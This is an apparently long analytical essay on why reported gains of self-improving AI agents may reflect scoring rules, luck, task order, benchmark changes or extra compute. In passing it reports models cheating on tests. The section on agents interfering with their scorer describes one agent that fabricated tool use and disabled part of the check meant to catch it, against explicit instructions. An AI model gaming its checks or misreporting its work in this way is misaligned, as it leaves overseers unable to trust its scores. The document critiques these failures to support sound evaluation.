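The choice of scoring rule can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose a successor never cheats and solves 50% of the same tasks, and the first model could have done the same without cheating. The successor would appear to have improved from 30% to 50% if cheating counts as failure, but to have declined from 70% to 50% if it counts as success.

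Real models differ this much in how often they cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, puts the chance of cheating at 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok. The security company Gray Swan found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Both tests target cheating specifically, so the rates may be lower in ordinary work. METR also believes the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, and undetected cheating still counts as success.

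Evaluators sometimes revise a scoring rule soon after publishing it. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, in March 2026. In the first version of its paper, the best score was 0.37%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. After the April rescoring, the best was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The top score rose by about a third, although both models dated from February.

### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring

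Even a scoring rule that never changes can make an improvement look large or small. Suppose an agent completes each step of a ten-step task correctly 90% of the time, independently of the other steps. It scores 90% if each step earns credit, but 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, if only a fully correct task counts. If the agent improves to 95% per step, its score rises from 90% to 95% under the first rule and from about 35% to about 60% under the second.

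Improvement looks more abrupt on longer tasks under the all-or-nothing rule. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 0.5% of 50-step tasks, while an agent at 95% completes 8% and one at 99% completes 61%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, where only a complete repair counts. If each repair took ten independent steps, the agent's success rate per step would have risen from about 85% to about 93%. The gain is real, because a half-finished repair is of little use to a programmer, but it doesn't mean the agent became two and a half times as good at each part of the work.

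Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric can make steady improvement look sudden. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities," which seemed absent in small language models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. In arithmetic, for example, the share of exactly correct answers jumped as models grew. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured how far each answer was from the right one, the same models improved smoothly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gave credit for close answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced sudden jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough metric.

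Jason Wei, who had led the earlier work on emergent abilities, replied in 2023 that the harsh metric is often the one people care about, because a nearly correct sum is still wrong. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text. They found that on some tasks performance stayed at chance until prediction reached a certain quality and then began to rise, even under smooth metrics. So the metric probably explains many of the sudden jumps but not all. Schaeffer and colleagues had not claimed that real emergence was impossible.

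The rule can also change which of two agents looks better. An agent that completes all ten steps on 60% of tasks and none on the rest scores 60% under either rule. The agent that gets 90% of steps right scores 90% with partial credit but 35% with all-or-nothing scoring, so its rank depends on the rule. Partial credit suits work that a person will finish, but for work that nobody will check, the agent that completes 60% of tasks is clearly the better choice.

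Two results for OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, don't show which model is ahead because they use different scoring rules. One model scored 20.6% under all-or-nothing scoring, and another scored 72.6% with partial credit. If every task had ten independent steps, the first model would be completing about 85% of its steps, compared with the second model's 73%. If every task had two independent steps, the first model would be completing only about 45%.

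### Agents that interfere with their own scorer

In the cases so far, the evaluators chose the scoring rule. A self-modifying agent can sometimes change it too, because the search keeps any edit that raises the score, whether or not the edit makes the agent better at the job. The written rule R stays fixed, but the rule that actually runs then depends on the agent, so the versions before and after the edit are scored by different rules.

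This happened in a side experiment that Zhang and colleagues ran with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Some agents made up results, claiming to have used tools they had not used. The researchers wrote a check for such claims and let the system improve its score on that check. One agent reached a perfect score by disabling part of what the check relied on, against explicit instructions, and it still made up results. The researchers found this by inspecting the agent's changes, which they would have had no reason to do from the score alone.

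Sakana AI, a Tokyo company whose researchers also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, had a more public failure in February 2025. It announced a system that writes programs for Nvidia's graphics chips and claimed that these programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code. Outsiders who ran some of the programs could not reproduce the largest gains, and one supposedly very fast program was slower than the code it replaced. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found ways around the evaluation code and withdrew the claims.

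These cases show that an automated search is good at finding errors in its own evaluation, and that an unusually large gain is a reason to inspect the scorer first. They don't show that self-improvement in general is an illusion. Neither case casts much doubt on the Darwin Gödel Machine's main result, since that gain carried over to Polyglot.

### Letting the evaluator improve too

Many kinds of work have no test suite that could serve as a fixed scorer. No program can determine whether a scientific paper is good, for example. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, first published in June 2026 and since revised, therefore lets the evaluators change during the search, but under restrictions.

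The system divides the search into periods and scores every agent within a period with the same frozen evaluator. Meanwhile, it develops rival evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. The anchor consists of real accept or reject decisions for paper reviewing, and marks given by people for proof grading. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the old evaluator only if it does better on the anchor.

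The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because mixing old and new scores would compare agents under two different rules. After a deletion, the ranking of agents changed and never returned to the old order, but when the designers kept the old scores, the ranking hardly changed.

The anchor also limits how much damage a bad replacement can do. If every evaluator's estimated accuracy on the anchor is within η of its true accuracy there, then

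Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η,

where Q is the true accuracy. With an error of at most 2 percentage points, for instance, a new evaluator can be at most 4 points worse than the one it replaces.

The best evidence for the system comes from programming, where the final score comes from tests and the evolving reviewer only helps guide the search. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the system's agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, against 75.0% for an agent found by a search with a fixed evaluator. Both agents ran GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, and the same model in a simple scaffold solved 68.8%. A change of scoring rule can't explain these differences, because all three were scored by the same kind of test. The advantage over the simple scaffold shrinks from 13.3 points at low effort to 2.7 points at high effort. On Polyglot, the system scored 71.7% against 69.9% and used fewer tokens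 in the search.

The results for paper writing are harder to interpret. Four automatic reviewers judged papers from a writing agent developed with a fixed evaluator and from one developed with evolving evaluators, at about the same search cost:

| Reviewer | Accepted, fixed evaluator | Accepted, evolving evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana's prompted reviewer | 1% | 2% |
| Reviewer from *Hyperagents* | 12% | 43% |
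| Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 81% |
| The system's own strict reviewer | 10% | 29% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% |

All four reviewers accepted the second agent's papers at a higher rate, although the difference in the first row is well within the error. Their agreement makes it less likely that the agent merely learned to please one reviewer. The acceptance rates are not very informative on their own, since those for the same agent's papers ranged from 2% to 81%. One of the four reviewers came out of the same search as the winning agent. Excluding that reviewer lowers the ratio between the two averages from 1.78 to 1.64, so most of the advantage remains.

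But no person read any of these papers, and automatic reviewers can share faults. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted machine-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Running such a reviewer more often wouldn't correct this. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) had two models rank their own answers repeatedly. With more compute, the rankings became more consistent, but the models still preferred some wrong answers to right ones. The researchers estimated that such systematic errors would eventually account for 91% to 99% of all ranking errors.

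The Red Queen system counters the bias by collecting machine-written papers that the old reviewer accepted and rewarding new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepts human and machine papers at similar rates and still agrees with 80% of the human decisions. Similar rates may still be wrong, because the machine papers may deserve to be accepted more or less often than the human ones, and the anchor has no examples that would settle this.

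For mathematical proofs, whether the evolved agent beats a proof-writing system designed by people depends on the grader and the scoring rule. The evolved agent averaged 4.33 out of 7, and the human-designed system averaged 4.07. Without the system's own grader on the panel, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08. If only full marks count, the human-designed system leads by 55.0% to 48.3%, because the evolved agent wrote more proofs that were nearly complete. All these differences could be due to chance.

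The anchor therefore resolves the objection when people can check an evaluator's accuracy on examples like those it will judge. It helps less with the agents that write papers and proofs. The designers acknowledge that these agents have no anchor of their own, so the system can identify the best writer under each evaluator but not across the whole search.

### Rescoring both versions

Two precautions deal with most of these problems. The first is to keep the scorer where the agent can't reach it, by running it separately on the finished output, with the code and the expected answers out of the agent's sight. The second is to score the old and new versions of the agent under both the old and new rules. For the ten-step task above, this gives four numbers:

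| | All-or-nothing | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 35% | 90% |
| New agent | 60% | 95% |

Suppose a developer switched to partial credit and reported a rise from 35% to 95%. The table shows that the new agent is better by 25 points under the old rule and by 5 under partial credit, and that most of the reported 60 points came from the switch. The 60 points have no single correct division. Changing the rule first attributes 55 points to the rule and 5 to the agent, while changing the agent first attributes 35 to the rule and 25 to the agent. A careful report would give both agents' scores under both rules.

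Rescoring usually takes little compute, because it needs only the saved outputs, not another run of the agent. This is why METR could correct its whole series in March, and why Fithian and ErnestScribbler could test other rules on it. Applying a rule about cheating also requires the full logs, since the final output may look the same whether or not the agent cheated.

If the two rules disagree about which version is better, the developer can claim an improvement only under a named rule, and has to explain why that rule fits the intended use. Even when they agree, the new agent has an advantage under whichever rule guided its development, because the search kept edits that scored well on that rule. Sealing the scorer so that the agent can't alter it doesn't remove this advantage, because the agent can still exploit a weak test. A scorer that wasn't used in the search gives a better estimate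 of the gain, especially if people also read a sample of the outputs that passed.

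## The case that the tasks changed or the result is luck

An agent's score can rise by chance even when the scoring rule stays fixed. A self-improvement system usually tests dozens of versions on a limited number of tasks and reports the highest score. The highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. The order, number or content of the tasks can also change between two measurements.

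### The best of 80 equal agents

Suppose a system produces 80 versions of an agent, but none of its edits makes any difference, so every version solves 30% of tasks in the long run. The system tests each version on 60 tasks and reports the best score.

Each score has a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.3 × 0.7/60) = 0.059,

where p is the true success rate and n is the number of tasks. Most versions will therefore score between about 24% and 36%. The highest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.43 standard errors above the mean, so the best version should score about

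0.30 + 2.43 × 0.059 = 0.44.

The system would report a rise from 30% to 44% although nothing improved. With 200 tasks, the standard error falls to 3.2 points and the best version should score about 38%. The best score rises slowly with the number of versions. On 60 tasks, it would be about 39% with 10 versions and about 49% with 1,000.

For equally capable versions, these figures are upper bounds. The calculation treats the 80 scores as independent, but all the versions face the same tasks, so an easy set of tasks raises every score together and no version stands out. The scores of equally capable versions differ mostly because of luck on single attempts, and this luck has less effect when tasks vary in difficulty. Tasks that every version always solves, or that no version can solve, add no noise. If 30% of the tasks were always solved and the rest never were, all 80 versions would score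 exactly 30%.

Repeated runs can be used to estimate how much uneven task difficulty reduces the noise in a score. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran one web-browsing agent three times on the 812 tasks in the WebArena benchmark. It solved 65.4% of the tasks at least once and 43.3% all three times, so 22.1% had mixed results. A task that the agent solves with probability p gives mixed results in three runs with probability 3p(1 − p), so the average of p(1 − p) is about 0.074. If every task were equally difficult, it would be 0.248 at the agent's average score of 54.8%. The noise, measured as a standard deviation, scales with the square root of this average, so it is a little over half of what the simple formula predicts. If the 60 tasks in the example were as uneven as WebArena's, the best of the 80 versions would score about 38% instead of 44%.

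Real edits do make some difference, and then the winner's lead is partly real. Hu and Tang derive the split. If the versions' true success rates vary with standard deviation s, and the noise that separates them has standard deviation e, then on average a share of

s²/(s² + e²)

of the winner's measured lead over the average version is real. Suppose s and e are both 5.9 points. The best of 80 versions then measures about 20 points above the average, and 10 of those points are luck. So a search can find a much better agent and still overstate how good it is.

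### Six tasks out of 60

Testing an agent on SWE-bench is expensive, so many studies of self-modifying agents use only 50 or 60 tasks. In the experiment by Robeyns and colleagues, the best version scored 53% on 50 tasks, and the last seven versions averaged about 45%. If those seven were equally good, the best of them should score up to about 54% by chance. Luck could therefore explain all of the last 8 points, but not the earlier rise from 17% to 45%.

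The comparisons between systems are more doubtful. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, reran two older systems from the same starting agent as their own, on the same 60 tasks. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, later did the same with the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Their own system edits an agent after comparing its logs on two tasks, or its log with another agent's log on the same task. Converted from percentages to tasks, the results are:

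| Study | System | Solved at the start | Solved by the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Robeyns and colleagues' system | 24 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Wang and colleagues | Darwin Gödel Machine | 24 of 60 | 32 of 60 |
| Wang and colleagues | Huxley-Gödel Machine | 24 of 60 | 34 of 60 |
| Liu and colleagues | Huxley-Gödel Machine | 41 of 60 | 44 of 60 |
| Liu and colleagues | Mendel Gödel Machine | 41 of 60 | 47 of 60 |

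Each new system beats the previous one by two or three tasks. Another run of the same searches could easily reverse the order.

The gains over the starting agents may be due to luck. Liu and colleagues' search made 24 edits, so it had at most 25 agents to choose from. The best of 25 equal agents with a true success rate of 68.3% should score up to 80% on 60 tasks, which is more than the 78.3% they report. That limit is probably too high, though, because the search had only 200 task attempts to share among all its agents and so likely chose the winner on fewer than 60 results.

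The scaffold's gain with another model is better evidence against luck. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced the original model, the starting scaffold solved 45% of the 60 tasks and the finished one 75%. Lucky attempts during the search could not have carried over into these new scores, so the finished scaffold is almost certainly better on these tasks. It could still suit these 60 tasks more than others.

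On Polyglot, luck does not explain the gain. The score on the small subset rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, and the finished agent then scored 93.3% on all 225 exercises, most of which the search had not used. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, because they used fixed subsets and repeated few searches, they are uncertain how much results vary between searches.

Wang and colleagues also ran a much larger search on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. They then tested the finished agent on SWE-bench Lite, another selection from SWE-bench, leaving out tasks that are also in Verified. The score on those unseen tasks rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, a gain of 5.3 points, compared with 8.2 points on the tasks that guided the search. Some of the difference is probably luck or overfitting, though the unseen tasks were also harder. SWE-agent, a scaffold built by people, solved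 39.6% of the unseen tasks with the same model, one task fewer out of 207 than the finished agent.

### Choosing on one set and reporting on another

A developer can avoid most of the winner's curse by choosing the agent on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* divides the Polyglot exercises into 16 for calibration, 64 for steering the search and 145 that are held out. HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises, gets a similar split with 100 held out. Each search returns the agent that solved the most steering tasks, or the earliest if several tie. The study reports only that agent's held-out score, averaged over 12 complete runs.

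The study compares the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule for picking parents with its own rule, which predicts from the text of an edit whether the edit is worth testing. It also reports the best of 96 calibration edits:

| Held-out tasks and model | Starting agent | Best of 96 edits | Huxley-Gödel rule | Study's own rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-4o | 81.2% | 82.8% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| HumanEval+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.3% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
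| Polyglot, GPT-4o | 22.0% | 24.2% | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| Polyglot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.4% | 60.6% | 64.0% | 65.2% |

The full searches gained 3.7 to 7.8 points. This is good evidence that editing a scaffold can help on tasks outside the search. It also suggests that gains of this size are more typical than the 10 or 17 points studies find on the tasks they searched with, although the benchmarks and starting agents differ.

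Hu and Tang measured how far a search's own score can differ from its score on held-out questions. In their experiments, a small Qwen model repeatedly rewrites its own instruction. Each round produces four rewrites, and the loop keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction on a fixed selection set of questions. Another 600 questions, which the loop never uses, give the held-out score. With 16 questions in the selection set, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points above the held-out score. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

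The overstatement was most serious when there was little left to improve. Hu and Tang started some loops from an instruction that was already good and gave them 16 questions to select on. The reported gains were 12.5 points at classifying questions and 14.1 points at sorting bank customers' requests, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. In other cases, the gain was real but overstated. With 16 questions, the reported gain for GEPA, an existing tool for rewriting instructions, was 38.8 points, while the real gain was 19.2.

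Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not help over whole runs, possibly because an instruction with a lucky score is harder to replace when later rewrites have to beat that inflated score. A small audit, which scored the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions, was better at correcting the reported gain. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Hu and Tang did not test agents or programming tasks, but they expect a larger winner's curse when attempts are more random, as they probably are for most agents.

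Longer research tasks also need hidden tests to separate real improvement from luck. In Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* (2026), agents work for 24 hours on each of 29 machine-learning problems. They can submit as often as they like but see only a validation score. Whenever a submission sets a new validation record, the evaluators also score it on hidden tests. The validation record can never fall, so with repeated submissions it can rise through luck alone. In Bespoke Labs' example, the hidden score sometimes falls when the validation record rises. Models that submitted more often did not do better on the hidden tests.

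Held-out tasks stop working as a control if someone picks the best of several results on them. *EvoAgentBench* tests four self-improvement methods in each of 20 combinations of agent, model and type of work, using separate tasks for training and testing. The best method beat the agent that did not evolve in 18 of the 20 combinations, but only 42 of the 80 individual results were gains, while 35 were losses and 3 showed no change. If each method had an even chance of helping or hurting, the best of four would show a gain in about 19 of 20 combinations.

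The average gain over all 80 results is 2.3 points. More than half of that comes from a single combination, in which all four methods gained between 17 and 40 points on software repairs. The agent without any method scored 25.0% there, although the same scaffold with a smaller model scored 38.5%. All four gains are measured against that 25.0%, so if that score was low by chance, all four are inflated. Alternatively, the scaffold may have suited the larger model badly, in which case the methods fixed a real weakness.

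### The order of the tasks

An agent that keeps notes can also benefit from a convenient task order. Ye and colleagues at Salesforce tested two note-keeping methods on three web-browsing benchmarks. Agent Workflow Memory writes a short procedure after each success and shows the agent all its procedures on later tasks. ReasoningBank writes lessons from both successes and failures and retrieves the most relevant ones.

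Ye and colleagues ran each method three times on each of three benchmarks, WebArena, VisualWebArena (910 tasks that involve images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software), with GPT-5-mini as the model. They told the memory system whether each attempt had really succeeded, so wrong guesses about success could not explain a poor result.

Memory helped very little in the benchmarks' default order:

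| Average score over three runs | WebArena | VisualWebArena | SCUBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8% | 54.9% | 29.7% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1% | 54.5% | 28.0% |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3% | 55.6% | 31.1% |

ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain on WebArena has a p-value of 0.23, meaning a difference at least this large would appear in about 23% of such experiments if memory had no effect. With six runs the p-value fell to 0.07, so a small benefit is plausible.

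The original ReasoningBank study reported a much larger gain, from 46.7% to 53.9%, on 684 WebArena tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ye and colleagues used the same model and found a rise from 49.0% to 51.0% over three runs. The two studies used different scaffolds and task sets, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that memory adds less to an agent that already works well.

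The default task order mattered. It mostly runs from easy to hard, perhaps because the benchmark writers began with simple tasks. In two of the three sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the success rate of the agent without memory started at about 75% and fell below 40% after task 150. An agent with memory therefore begins by collecting notes from tasks it can solve.

Ye and colleagues shuffled the WebArena tasks in two ways. ReasoningBank's score fell to 49.8% and 50.7%, an average of 4.5 points below the agent without memory. Agent Workflow Memory scored 49.1% and 49.8%. So the same method appears to help or harm the agent depending on the order of the tasks.

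The effect is not universal. On VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank scored slightly higher in both shuffled orders than in the default one. Two other models on WebArena did worse with shuffled tasks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro ended only 1.0 point below its score without memory. An easy-to-hard order is also a good way to teach an agent, if its users can arrange one. A study that uses such an order can support the claim that the agent improves when easy tasks come first, but not that it improves when requests arrive in any order.

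### How wrong lessons spread

Memory also seemed to increase the differences between runs. Ye and colleagues compared the standard deviation of scores with and without memory in 24 cases (two methods on each of 12 groups of tasks). It rose in 17, stayed the same in 2 and fell in 5. In 11 cases it rose by more than half. For WebArena's tasks on GitLab, a site for sharing code, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

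However, three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Even if memory had no effect on the spread, it would rise by more than half in about 7 of the 24 cases by chance. The two methods also share one baseline, so the 24 cases are not independent. The spread rose in 7 of 12 cases with GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The evidence that memory generally increases the spread is therefore moderate at best. There is strong evidence against relying on single runs. In one set of three runs with GPT-OSS-120B, the best and worst scores differed by 13.2 points.

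The agents' notes suggest how a small accident can increasingly affect an agent's behavior. On the map tasks, the website sometimes failed to return a route, so the agent estimated the distance from the coordinates with the haversine formula, which gives the straight-line distance over the Earth's surface. The estimate was sometimes good enough to pass, so the agent saved the trick and used it more and more. Agents that found the trick early in a run used it more often than agents that found it late.

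Other notes recommended actions that the agent could not take, such as calling a website's API when it had only a browser. Ye and colleagues suspected that the system writing the notes knew too little about the tasks and the environment, so they gave that system the scoring criteria, reports of failed clicks, and clearer instructions about what the agent could do.

ReasoningBank's scores in the two shuffled orders rose from 49.8% to 52.7% and from 50.7% to 51.8%. Ye and colleagues state that this recovered 31% of the loss, but by their printed scores the average gain of 2.0 points is about 44% of the 4.5-point loss, or 33% of the drop from the default-order score. The agent still performed worse with memory than without it, and most of the loss has no confirmed explanation.

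### When the benchmark itself changes

Two scores on the same benchmark may come from different sets of tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, uses 484. When evaluators leave tasks out, it is usually because those tasks don't run reliably on their computers.

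Leaving tasks out of a benchmark can change a score by several points. An agent that solves 334 of 477 tasks scores 70.0%. On the full set of 500, it would score between 66.8% and 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

Corrections to a benchmark can have a larger effect. A corrected version of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, came out in June 2026. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, that same year.

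Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and 20 of them have faulty tests that reject correct solutions. An old agent passes 60 of the 80 sound tasks and none of the faulty ones, so it scores 60%. The developers then remove the faulty tasks, and a new agent scores 78% on the revised set. Comparing the two published scores gives a gain of 18 points, but the old agent would have scored 75% on the revised set, so the real gain is 3 points.

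The published 60% is not enough to calculate the old agent's score on the revised tasks, because it doesn't show which tasks the agent solved. If the revision only removed tasks or corrected their tests, the old agent's saved outputs are enough, as with a new scoring rule. If the developers rewrote the problems, somebody has to run the old agent again, because its saved outputs are answers to the old wording. That may be impossible if the company has withdrawn the old model.

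Benchmark revisions probably raise scores more often than they lower them, because maintainers are likely to look for faults in the tasks that strong agents keep failing. They will find tests that are too strict this way but miss tests that are too lenient, since agents pass those.

A faulty task can also affect later tasks if the agent learns from its results. In one WebArena task, the agent has to find how much a customer spent on a certain day. The expected answer is "0", and the scorer rejected the correct answer "$0.00". The agent concluded that it had missed something and saved a note about checking other accounts for missing orders. Correcting the scorer later would change the result for this task, but not the note's effect on the tasks that followed. Rescoring saved outputs is therefore not enough, and a fair comparison needs a new run from the beginning.

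Old scores can also mislead if the model was trained on the test tasks. The repairs in SWE-bench are public, so they may be in a model's training data. If the starting and finished agents use the same model, training on the repairs raises both scores and doesn't explain the difference between them, unless the new scaffold makes the repairs easier to recall. It is a bigger problem when the agents use different models.

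Wang and colleagues tested their finished agent on SWE-bench-Live, a more recent benchmark, to address this concern. It scored 27.0% on the Lite version, against a previous best of 24.7%. This result makes it less likely that the agent depended on remembered answers. Without a score for the starting agent, though, the result doesn't show how much the agent improved.

### Intervals for paired differences

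When two agents attempt the same tasks, the tasks that both solve or both fail tell us nothing about which agent is better. Only the tasks with different results matter. Let q be the share of such tasks and Δ the difference between the two scores. The standard error of the difference is then

SE(Δ) = √((q − Δ²)/n).

Liu and colleagues report a gain of six tasks out of 60, or 10 points. If the new agent solved six tasks that the old one failed and lost none, q (the share of tasks on which the two agents' results differ) is 0.10, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 2 to 18 points. If it solved nine new tasks and lost three, q is 0.20 and the interval runs from −1 to 21. The two percentages that a paper usually prints don't distinguish these cases. With q at 0.20, a study would need about 316 tasks for a 5-point gain to be twice its standard error.

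This interval describes only one finished agent, and only if those tasks were not used to choose it. Testing whether the method works requires repeating the whole search, because another run might produce a better or worse agent. For an agent with memory, each repetition should present the tasks in a newly shuffled order. Running the unchanged agent the same number of times shows how much of the spread in scores occurs without self-improvement.

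*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* applies the pairing to whole runs. On HumanEval+ with GPT-4o, its search beat a simpler version of itself by 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 5.0 over 12 runs. It beat the Huxley-Gödel rule by 1.9 points, but the interval ran from −0.9 to 4.7, so those two may be equally good. With only three runs and the same spread between them, the interval around the 2.8 points would have extended about 8.5 points in each direction.

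## The case that extra compute did the work

A gain that holds up in repeated runs and on held-out tasks is probably not luck, but it may still come from spending more on each task. Extra compute can enter a comparison between two versions of an agent in six places:

- the number of attempts at each task
- the length of the model's reasoning before it acts
- the number of steps, such as running the tests after every edit
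- the time limit
- the speed and memory of the machine
- the search that produced the new version, whose cost drops out of view once the finished agent runs on its own

Some kinds of extra compute can almost entirely replace a better scaffold. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, for example, longer reasoning removed most of the evolved coding scaffold's lead over a simple one.

### Three attempts and a checker

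If an agent has a 20% chance of solving any task, the pass@k formula gives it a score of 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, with three attempts and a perfect checker. If it instead solves half the tasks 40% of the time and never solves the other half, its score with three attempts is 39%.

Real checkers let some wrong answers through. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and also a share f of the wrong ones. The agent submits the first answer the checker accepts, or its last answer if the checker accepts none. With a success rate of p per attempt, three attempts solve the task with probability

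p × (1 + r + r²), where r = (1 − p)(1 − f).

Here r is the chance that an attempt is wrong and the checker catches it.

| Checker | 20% chance on every task | 40% on half the tasks, none on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20% | 20% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers | 31% | 28% |
| Accepts a quarter of the wrong answers | 39% | 33% |
| Perfect | 49% | 39% |

More attempts don't make up for a weak checker. Even with unlimited attempts, the agent's success rate on a task can't exceed p/(p + (1 − p)f). If a single attempt is right 20% of the time (p = 0.2) and the checker accepts half of the wrong answers (f = 0.5), the ceiling is 33%, and the agent reaches 31% after three attempts. If the checker accepted only 5% of wrong answers, the ceiling would be 83%. So whether repeated attempts can explain a gain depends heavily on how well the agent can tell right answers from wrong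 ones.

### How much repeated attempts can explain

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent writes up to three patches and uses the project's existing tests to pick one. In the code that Zhang and colleagues print, a language model breaks ties. Under the benchmark's rules, this still counts as one attempt because the agent submits only one patch.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their better agents cost more to run than the starting agent, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

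The starting agent solved 20% of the tasks and the finished one 50%. Three attempts by the starting agent with a perfect checker would give almost the same result, 49%, but the match is more a coincidence than an explanation. The 49% assumes that every task is equally hard, and the starting agent probably had no chance of solving some SWE-bench tasks. It also assumes a perfect checker, but the project's existing tests mostly passed before the repair, so they can show that a patch broke something but usually not that it fixed the reported bug.

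The results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet are even harder to explain by repeated attempts. The model solved 19.0% of the tasks in the starting scaffold and 59.5% in the finished one. Three independent attempts at each task, with a perfect checker, would raise the starting score to 47% at most, and to less if some tasks are harder than others. The finished scaffold's score is about 12 points above that limit, roughly twice the standard error of the difference. The limit is also very generous, so better tools almost certainly contributed.

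Extra compute is a more plausible explanation for the gains in the other transfer tests. The agent developed on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, below the 37% limit for three attempts. With o3-mini on SWE-bench, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%, below the limit of 54%. Repeated attempts alone could produce gains of that size if the checker were good enough.

These limits apply to independent attempts, but the finished agent reads its earlier patches before writing the next one. A direct test would give the starting agent three attempts per task, with the same tests and tie-breaking model as the finished agent. Zhang and colleagues estimate a cost of $350 for 60 tasks, so three attempts at each of 200 tasks would have cost about $3,500, compared with $22,000 for the whole run.

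### Self-correction, repair and plain retries

The same problem came up in 2023, when many researchers tried to improve language models by having them criticise their own answers. In multi-agent debate, a popular method, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise. Debate did better than a single answer, but it also involves generating many more answers, and taking a simple vote over several answers, called self-consistency, improves accuracy too.

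Voting helps whenever the right answer is the most common one. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, a vote over three independent answers is right 65% of the time, and a vote over nine is right 73%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, a vote over nine lowers that to 27%.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) compares debate between agents with voting. A debate among three agents did slightly better than a vote over three answers, but the debate produced six answers because each agent answered once and revised once. When the vote also had six answers, debate did significantly worse. The study therefore attributes the improvement to the extra answers rather than the criticism.

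Olausson and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison for programming in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* A model wrote a program, read the error, explained the fault and tried to fix it. They counted each repair as another sample and compared the results with those from writing the same number of fresh programs. The gains from repair were often modest, varied between sets of problems, and sometimes disappeared. Repair worked better when a stronger model or a person explained the error, which suggests that finding the fault was harder for these models than fixing it.

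This result may not hold for current agents, because a model from 2023 was bad at diagnosing its own errors and a current one may be much better at it. The same baseline still applies to current agents.

Kapoor and colleagues (2024) applied it to whole agents in *AI Agents That Matter*. They compared elaborate published agents with very simple ones on HumanEval, the original version of HumanEval+. One simple agent called the model again, up to five times, if its program failed the example tests in the exercise. Another did the same but made the model's output a little more random each time. This second agent matched the accuracy of the best elaborate agents, within the margin of error. Two of the elaborate agents cost over 50% more to run than it did, and a third cost over 50 times more.

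Kapoor and colleagues recommended plotting accuracy against cost instead of ranking agents by accuracy alone. An agent is worth considering only if no other agent is both cheaper and at least as accurate.

### What a larger budget buys

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, tested five cheap models on 350 tasks in mathematics, programming, app workflows and command-line work. Each model answered once with a generous token limit, then again with up to two or four times that limit. The researchers counted every call against these limits, including calls that criticised an answer or chose between answers. They finalised the task set before the first test and had not used any of the tasks in development.

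On programming, the five models each attempted 100 tasks, which gives 500 results:

| Method | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|
| One program | 419 |
| Two programs, choice by the example tests in the task | 450 |
| Three programs, choice by the model | 376 |
| The same three, keeping the first usable one if the model names none | 437 |
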